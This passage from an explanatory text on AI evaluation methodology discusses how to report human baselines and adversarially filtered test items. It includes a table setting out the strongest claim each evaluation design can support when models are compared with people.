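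For chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify any human summary score that is neither an average nor the same measure they use for the model. Developers would therefore have to justify comparing one model's score with that of the best member of a human panel. It also asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why and provide another reference point, such as expert judgment.

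Good recruitment and clear instructions can't undo the effect of filtering the items, so a useful report also states how many candidate items there were, which models were used to filter them and by what rule, and whether the final scores came from new answers or from those used in the filtering.

### The strongest claim each design supports

The table applies only if the answer key is sound, the conditions are comparable, and there are enough answers to rule out chance. "These people" means the group tested, or a wider group if the researchers sampled properly from it.

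| Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| The answers that the filter used to select items | "The model failed each of these items at least once." |
| Fresh answers from both sides on items selected against the model | "The model does worse than these people on these items." |
| Both sides' scores on a random sample of the pool, or on solved and failed items with correct weights | "The model does worse than these people on items from this pool." |
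| The same, with a pool drawn from real use | "The model does worse than these people in this use." |
| Fresh answers on one set selected against the model and another selected against people | "The model trails these people by this much on items chosen to defeat it, and leads or trails them by this much on items chosen to defeat people." |
| An equal search for failures on both sides | "These searchers found it easier to make the model fail than to make these people fail." |
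| Answers to many items, including anchor items that researchers can justify without using the scores | "The model has less of the ability that these anchor items measure than these people do." |
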